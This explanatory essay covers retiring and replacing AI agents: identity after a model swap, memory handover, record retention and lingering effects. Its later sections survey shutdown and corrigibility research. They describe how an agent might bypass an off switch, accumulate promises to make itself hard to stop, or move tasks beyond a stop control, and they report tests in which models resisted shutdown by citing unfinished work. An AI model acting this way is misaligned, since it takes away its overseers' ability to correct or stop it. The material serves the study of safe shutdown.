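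Replacing an agent's model does not change the suppliers' legal position, because the firm remains the party to each contract. Whether it is still the same agent matters more in schemes where agents hold contracts in their own names. Ruan (2026) proposes such a scheme in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, with each agent a legally identifiable business that has its own identifier and reputation score. If an agent's model changes, it could keep its identifier, reputation and contracts, or it could count as a new entity. Ruan acknowledges that this question "has no specified answer" in the scheme.

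Ruan suggests that future work distinguish minor updates from major ones. After a minor update, the agent would take a shorter test and keep its identity. A major update, meaning a change to the model's architecture, would require full certification and a new identifier. Every open contract would then have to be novated, with the consent of all parties, or terminated.

That line would be hard to apply because a firm that rents a model usually can't see whether the model's architecture has changed. The rule would also let any supplier renegotiate its price whenever a provider retired a model. In *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of agent markets, an agent that returns under a new identity loses both its reputation and the track record behind it. The paper is concerned with agents that misbehaved, but an honest firm could suffer the same loss if a retirement forced it to take a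 new identifier. To prevent this, the register would have to link the successor to its predecessor, which would also stop a dishonest operator from escaping a bad record by replacing its agent.

Other proposals let the parties decide. Under *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026), a new version of a contract takes effect only when it accounts for every outstanding obligation and the required companies have confirmed it. *Anumati* (2026) adds a fingerprint, computed from an agent's model, tools and settings, to each record of the agent's consent. A bank could require new consent after any change, while a low-stakes service might require it only after a new version.

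Suppliers and clients may care more about how the agent behaves than about its legal identity. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested behavior in 5,760 runs with three models. In the main comparison, each model received the same description of a rule-following assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The researchers asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a multiple-choice case from one of 12 regulated fields, and then challenged its answer.

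Every model promised strong compliance in every run. After the challenge, Gemma complied in 97.1% of cases, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek changed the rate no more than rerunning the same model did, but switching between Gemma and either of the others made a measurable difference. These differences are small, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely larger than chance would produce. More usefully for an operator, asking the new model whether it would follow the rules revealed nothing. The description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points without clearly affecting the others, so instructions that improve one model's compliance may do little for its successor's.

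The form of an agent's memory also affects how well it carries over to a new model. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which records with fixed fields carried over reliably, while condensed prose notes shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the direction of the switch. The planner's false guest count came from condensed notes, so the firm has two reasons to keep such figures in a structured ledger.

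Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define the agent as its identity, memory and code, and treat the model as a replaceable part. On this view, the planner stays the same agent if all three have a documented history and only one copy has authority to continue. The last condition rules out a common accident, where somebody copies the files to a new server and leaves the old agent running under the same name. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from one model and agent program to another and back five times. It completed its task on the first attempt each time, though they don't claim that it behaved identically. Their safeguards can't restrain an old copy that still has working credentials, so only the outside services can refuse it.

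A firm may also change models while a payment is unresolved. In *HGC*, Majid (2026) proposes that the firm's own system, the host, should keep the permissions and the record of everything sent, so that only the agent program changes. The host blocks the old agent from acting before it lets the new one act. In Majid's example, the reply to a purchase order gets lost just before the switch. The new agent proposes the same purchase under a new number, and the host holds the request until a query finds the original order.

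This would prevent a second hotel deposit, but the firm might lose the theatre seats. By default, Majid's host blocks every governed action in the same piece of work while one outcome is unknown. With the deposit unresolved, the new planner couldn't pay the theatre by Friday unless the host had rules showing that the two payments were independent or an authorised person allowed an exception. The design also requires a separate decision before a new provider sees confidential data, and the firm could easily forget this when it sends its guests' dietary details to another company's model. Majid has published the design without an implementation or measurements.

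### What to keep and what to delete

Ruan points to a conflict between the right to erasure in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the rules that require financial firms to keep records for audits. The right has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. These exceptions might cover a payment log but probably not a guest's taste for window seats, so the firm should decide separately which parts of the planner's memory to keep and which to delete.

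| Record | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|
| Ledger, contracts and confirmation numbers | keep until nobody can still bring a claim |
| Log of payments and approvals | keep for as long as tax and audit rules require |
| Guests' diets and other personal details | delete after the event, unless a dispute makes them relevant |
| Preferences and saved routines | check before giving them to a successor, otherwise delete |
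| Passwords and tokens | revoke, then destroy |

The archive should be readable but unable to run. If it contains working credentials and active schedules, someone who opens it to check an old booking could restart the planner by accident. Ruan proposes a "retired" status that takes an agent off the live register but preserves its contract record and reputation history, with a separate procedure for erasing specific entries.

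The firm should also save the model's answers as they come in, because it may not be able to reproduce them later. If a client asks in 2028 why the planner booked 80 seats, the model that made the choice will probably no longer be available.

The model itself may still exist after the agent is retired. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, of every model it has released publicly and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. Its reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models, safety, and the possibility that models have interests.

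Preserving a model's weights doesn't preserve a customer's agent, whose memory and ledger are separate, and it doesn't guarantee access to the model. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. It hasn't promised the same for other models.

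### What remains after removal

Even a complete retirement leaves traces in the organisation that used the agent. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the title phrase for effects of an AI system that continue to influence decisions, trust and people's abilities after the system has gone. The paper distinguishes six kinds, and the planner could leave all of them:

- **Data:** the firm's client file still says 80 guests.
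- **Procedures:** employees still order two coaches because the planner's checklist does.
- **Capability:** after months of relying on the planner, nobody remembers how to negotiate with a hotel.
- **Accountability:** no employee is responsible for complaints about its bookings.
- **Legitimacy:** suppliers distrust whatever the firm uses next.
- **Equity:** a guest who bought a train ticket because of a mistaken email is still out of pocket.

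Frimpong's best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, with dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021. Reports from that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

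The case shows that harm, distrust and unsettled responsibility can outlast a system by years. It is weaker evidence that staff keep thinking in a system's categories after the system is gone. To support that claim, Frimpong cites a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool learned to mark down women, but acknowledges that no public account shows how it affected later hiring. In a closer parallel from software, agents kept reproducing malicious skills after Chen, Feng and colleagues had deleted the originals. A successor that inherits the planner's routines could similarly repeat the planner's mistakes.

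Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. The organisation freezes the system's outputs and logs early on, then looks for contaminated data, compares working procedures from before and after the withdrawal, checks whether staff can still do the job, and gives affected people a way to seek redress. It also names an officer responsible for any remaining risk.

Frimpong points out that organisations would be producing the evidence most likely to be used against them. Few will do so voluntarily, so the paper proposes that regulators and large customers require it, and that honest reporting receive some legal protection. As a small first step, the planning firm's client could ask, before it signs a contract, which employee will be responsible for the bookings if the firm stops using its planner.

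## Whether the agent will accept being stopped

The methods described so far rely on the agent not trying to defeat them. A gate can block the planner's payments and a fence can reject its old credentials, but a capable enough agent might find a way around both or persuade its owner not to use them. An agent that picks whichever action best serves its goal has a reason to do this even without a survival instinct, because it will usually achieve more if it keeps running. Outstanding promises give it a further reason to continue, since stopping would break them.

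### The conditions of corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
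- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new agents. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

The planner isn't corrigible if it halts on request but nobody can halt the sub-agent that emails guests. Under the condition on repairs, if the planner notices that the owner's stop control no longer reaches a sub-agent, it should also fix the connection or tell the owner.

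Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would give the agent no reason to resist being stopped. They rejected penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because an agent that still gains from avoiding a stop will search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover.

### Utility indifference

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. A utility function assigns a number to each course of events, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. One function, *U*ₙ, describes the normal task, and another, *U*ₛ, rewards the agent for shutting down after the programmers press the button.

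Simply switching from *U*ₙ to *U*ₛ when somebody presses the button doesn't work. If shutting down is worth less than the task, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is worth more, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent between the two outcomes. Soares and colleagues do this by adding a compensating term, *f*, when somebody presses the button:

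*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = *U*ₙ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) without a press,

*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = *U*ₛ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) after a press,

where *f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁].

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the agent's two actions, *o* is what it observes between them, and E is the expected value. The term *f* adds the value the agent would have expected from the task and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The expected total is then the same whether or not somebody presses the button, so the agent won't give up any of the task's value to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody has pressed the button, *f* no longer depends on what the agent does, and the agent's best remaining action is to shut down.

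The flaw is that the agent also gains nothing by preparing for a stop. Suppose the planner is about to start a sub-agent. Adding a stop control takes some work, which lowers the expected value of the task from 100 to 99. Without the control, the sub-agent keeps running after a shutdown, so the shutdown is worth −50 instead of 0.

| | *U*ₙ without a press | *U*ₛ after a press | *f* | Total after a press |
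|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop control | 100 | −50 | 150 | 100 |
| Stop control | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The compensation fully offsets the bad shutdown, so the planner omits the control to save one unit of work. Soares and colleagues prove that it would omit the control however small the saving and however bad the shutdown. For the same reason, it would skip writing a note to tell an employee that the caterer expects an answer, because the note is useful only after a stop. A planner built this way would accept being stopped but would leave its affairs in disorder.

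The formula can also reward an agent for causing its own shutdown. In another of their examples, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, the expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads. The formula then values both results at 10, so the agent builds the arm.

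A later variant, causal indifference, fixes the problem with sub-agents. The agent looks for a plan that does well both if the stop comes and if it doesn't, and ignores any influence it has over which happens. With equal weights, the plan with the stop control scores 99 and the plan without it scores 50, so the planner adds the control. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) points out that this variant still doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed.

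### The off-switch game

An agent may have a reason to accept a stop if the person at the switch knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how much it would help. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

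Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot's three choices have these expected values:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Turning itself off:** 0.
- **Deferring to a human who knows the action's value:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the human prevents the harmful action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

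Human error weakens this incentive. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, deferring yields 6(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 6 − 10*q*, so the robot does better by acting once *q* exceeds 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is good would bypass the switch if there were any chance of a mistaken stop. That can be sensible. In the paper's example, a big red off switch would be a bad idea in a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. But a robot can also be certain and wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

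Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that uncertain would be of little use. The game also assumes that the robot can learn the action's value only from the human. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

### Obligations the human doesn't know about

The game gives a shutdown a value of zero, which is too simple for an agent with promises outstanding. The following extension adds a cost *c* for obligations that a shutdown would abandon, and assumes the human doesn't know about them. The human still stops the harmful action, but the stop now costs *c*, so deferring yields

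0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−*c*) = 6 − 0.4*c*.

Acting at once still yields 2, because the agent keeps running and can meet its obligations. When *c* is above 10, the agent does better by not deferring, even though it only wants to benefit the human and the human judges the action itself perfectly.

| | *c* = 5 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defer, human doesn't know | 4 | 2 | 0 |
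| Defer, agent has told the human | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Defer, someone settles the obligations for 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

If the agent tells the human the size of the shutdown loss, *c*, the human can compare it with the loss of 10 from the action and choose the smaller. Deferring then never yields less than 2, so the agent gains nothing by bypassing the switch. But when *c* is 15, the human lets the harmful action go ahead because a shutdown would cause a larger loss.

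Settling the obligations works better. Suppose an employee can take them over, which reduces the payoff by 1 and is needed only if the firm stops the agent. Deferring then yields 6 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, however large *c* would otherwise have been. In the planner's case, an employee could give the caterer its answer.

### When a shutdown does no harm

Carey and Everitt define three properties that together make an agent safe to stop:

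- **Obedience:** whenever the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue would be worse. The agent has to ensure this, for example by not deceiving the human.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero for the human.

An agent with all three properties provably has an expected value of at least zero for the human. An agent without caution could obey every order and still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would ask for it.

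The hidden obligations above can make caution harmful. If *c* is 20, an obedient agent with a vigilant human yields 6 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the human would have been better off without the agent. Vigilance doesn't prevent this, because a vigilant human always stops the agent when needed but may also stop it unnecessarily.

Caution and vigilance are hard to build into software because their definitions depend on what the human values, and a designer who could specify those values would have much less need for a stop button. As a partial substitute, Carey and Everitt suggest existing methods that favour small or reversible effects. For example, a planner that chose bookings with free cancellation would be closer to cautious than one that bought non-refundable tickets.

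Whether an agent obeys a shutdown command depends on what counts as a shutdown. Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem of halting in a safe state with an agent that is constructing a building. If the agent suddenly stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Carey and Everitt say that an agent should ideally stop influencing the world and return control to the user responsibly.

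### Thornley's theorem and proposal

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that is neutral about how long it runs. The proposal responds to a theorem that Thornley published in 2024 and that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it. It assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result.

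Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button is not pressed will reliably prevent a press, and an agent that prefers the outcome it expects after a press will reliably press the button itself. An agent will leave the button alone only if it prefers neither outcome, and a small change is normally enough to create a preference. If the planner rated stopping today and running until Friday as exactly equal, one extra booking on Thursday would make it prefer to run.

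Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run equally long, a condition called POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole run from start to shutdown. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. The planner could prefer a week with ten good bookings to a week with nine, but it would have no preference between a week and a single day's work, however good the week was.

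With some further assumptions about competent agents, Thornley proves that a POST agent never gives up anything to change how long it is likely to run. For example, a POST agent that makes paperclips would not give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, even if resisting made it much more likely to run for a second step.

| | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two steps | Expected total |
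|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the totals and resists shutdown, while a POST agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives the POST agent one more paperclip at either length, so it always allows shutdown.

The argument requires that resisting shutdown use up resources the agent could have put toward its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true but discusses exceptions, such as an agent that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. The planner could similarly move its reminders to an outside scheduler that the owner's stop control doesn't reach. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

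Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to create sub-agents is to copy itself, and that the copies would also be neutral. This argument doesn't cover a planner that gives work to programs built on other models.

### Would a neutral agent leave its affairs in order?

POST alone doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify what the agent should value among lives of the same length. Thornley derives a fuller decision rule, Neutrality+, for such an agent. For each option, the agent calculates the expected utility at each possible length of life, then adds the results without weighting them by how likely each length is.

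Suppose the planner can spend the next hour either making two bookings or making one and writing a handover note about the caterer. Each booking is worth 1. If the firm stops the planner after that hour and there is no note, nobody answers the caterer, which subtracts 5. If the planner runs for a second hour, it answers the caterer itself and makes two more bookings, whether or not it wrote the note.

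| | Stops after one hour | Stops after two hours | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bookings, no note | 2 − 5 = −3 | 4 | 1 |
| One booking and a note | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The planner writes the note only because its preferences count what happens to the caterer after the planner stops. If they counted only the bookings it made, the totals would be 6 without the note and 4 with it, so the planner would skip the note and leave the caterer waiting.

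Even an agent that cares about the caterer can wrongly skip the handover note when there are many possible stopping times. Suppose the planner could stop after any number of hours from one to ten. Writing the note gains 4 if the planner stops after the first hour and loses 1 in each of the other nine cases, so the planner doesn't write it. It still doesn't write the note if the owner has announced a stop at the end of the hour and is 99% certain to carry it out, because Neutrality+ ignores how likely each stopping time is. A designer can train the agent to give some lengths of life more weight, but an announcement won't change those weights. To get the note, the owner would have to make writing it part of the agent's task.

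### Ranking deference above the task

Another approach is to make the agent value deference more than anything it could gain from its task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate goals, in this order:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that permanently remove options.
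5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, *α*₁*U*₁ + … + *α*₅*U*₅, in which the weights decrease down the list. They also have to satisfy conditions such as

*α*₁ > *α*₃ + ½*α*₄ + *Bα*₅,

where *B* is the most that the task can gain or lose. With large enough gaps between the weights, no task is valuable enough to justify bypassing the human. If the planner's promises count as part of its task, adding more of them can't change this.

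In the one-step version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. But an agent can defer perfectly and still leave its human worse off. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution, so somebody still has to deal with the obligations that a stop would abandon.

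The result for longer runs is much less useful for a long-lived agent. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2*Mγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *M* = *α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ + *α*₄ + *Bα*₅ and *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one. One of the margins is always smaller than *α*₄, and *M* is always larger than 4*α*₄, so the requirement can be met only if *γ* is below 1/9. Such an agent would value a result two steps away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one, which poorly suits a planner that makes arrangements weeks ahead.

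In Nayebi's design, every sub-agent inherits the same five goals. But an attacker could overwrite them, and no general test can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that does something forbidden only if a certain program eventually finishes. A test that worked for every agent could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

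Nayebi proves that a randomised test can check a limited number of steps in a reasonable time, with a small chance of error and without revealing the agent's private data. But a test of the next thousand steps does not cover later ones, so the owner of an agent that runs for months would have to repeat the test, especially after the agent's memory or tools had changed.

### Whether a promise should ever delay a stop

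One side of the debate holds that a stop must override every promise. In the extended off-switch game, the agent has a reason to bypass the human once *c* exceeds 10, and it can raise *c* by making more promises. If a planner could refuse any stop that would break a commitment, it could gain immunity from stops by taking on commitments. The planner wouldn't have to intend this, because developers who rewarded agents for finishing their work without interruption might unintentionally favour those with the most promises outstanding. A supplier that wanted more orders could also ask for promises that made the planner harder to stop.

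An exception would also rely on the agent's judgement of what it owes, which may be wrong. The planner wrongly believes that 80 people are expecting supper, so it would overestimate the harm of stopping. Agency law provides some support for a strict rule, since a principal can withdraw an agent's ordinary authority at any time, even after promising not to.

Thorstad makes the duty to stop depend on circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. The paper is mainly about stopping an agent whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and it doesn't discuss promises to third parties. But a duty that depends on circumstances could allow an agent to finish what it is doing first when stopping would do more harm.

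Thorstad also doubts the theorems show that agents are likely to resist being stopped in catastrophic cases. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. Thorstad compares this with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to stop gives an agent evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad accepts that agents may not always do what people want, but thinks it takes a further argument to show that they would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe.

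The other objection is that a strict rule makes agents less useful. In *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, Cullen and colleagues trained agents to follow Thornley's proposal, partly in simple grid games where they collect coins. Thorstad describes a game that lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button to add three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects extra coins, but a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it misses.

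Thornley would reply that an agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, so it wouldn't choose at random in this way. But a neutral planner still wouldn't pay $20 to renew its expiring cloud subscription just to keep itself running, even if the firm would gladly have paid. This drawback seems minor for an event planner, because the firm can renew the subscription itself. It would be more serious for an agent that works unsupervised for long periods.

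For most commitments, the strict rule is the better one. The firm can keep its promise to the caterer after the planner is stopped, because an employee can give the answer if the promise is in a ledger the employee can read. The case for an exception is strongest when nobody else can take over in time, as with heavy machinery or an electricity network. Even then, the operator can specify the closing steps in advance, so the agent can't create exceptions for itself by making promises.

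### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude comes close to the strict rule. Claude may disagree with an instruction and refuse to take part in a task, but it must not undermine the ability of those legitimately responsible for it to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. It may not resist through deception, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic wants Claude to give this priority even when its other values seem to conflict with it. The constitution also encourages Claude to bring work to an orderly close if it notices that no human knows the work is continuing.

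OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 versions, forbids models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. For long autonomous tasks, it adds limits that the model and user agree on beforehand. These cover what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must ask for approval. They include a shutdown timer, a time or condition that ends the work unless the user renews it.

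The timer would help the planner's owner because a known end date makes it possible to settle promises beforehand or avoid making any that fall due after it. It wouldn't help with an emergency stop. Neither company makes an exception for promises to third parties, so under both companies' rules the planner should stop and leave the firm to deal with the caterer.

Current models usually stop when told to, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found none that always did. Some cited unfinished work even after confirming that the request was genuine. In earlier tests that Thorstad reviews, clearer instructions reduced resistance and sometimes eliminated it.
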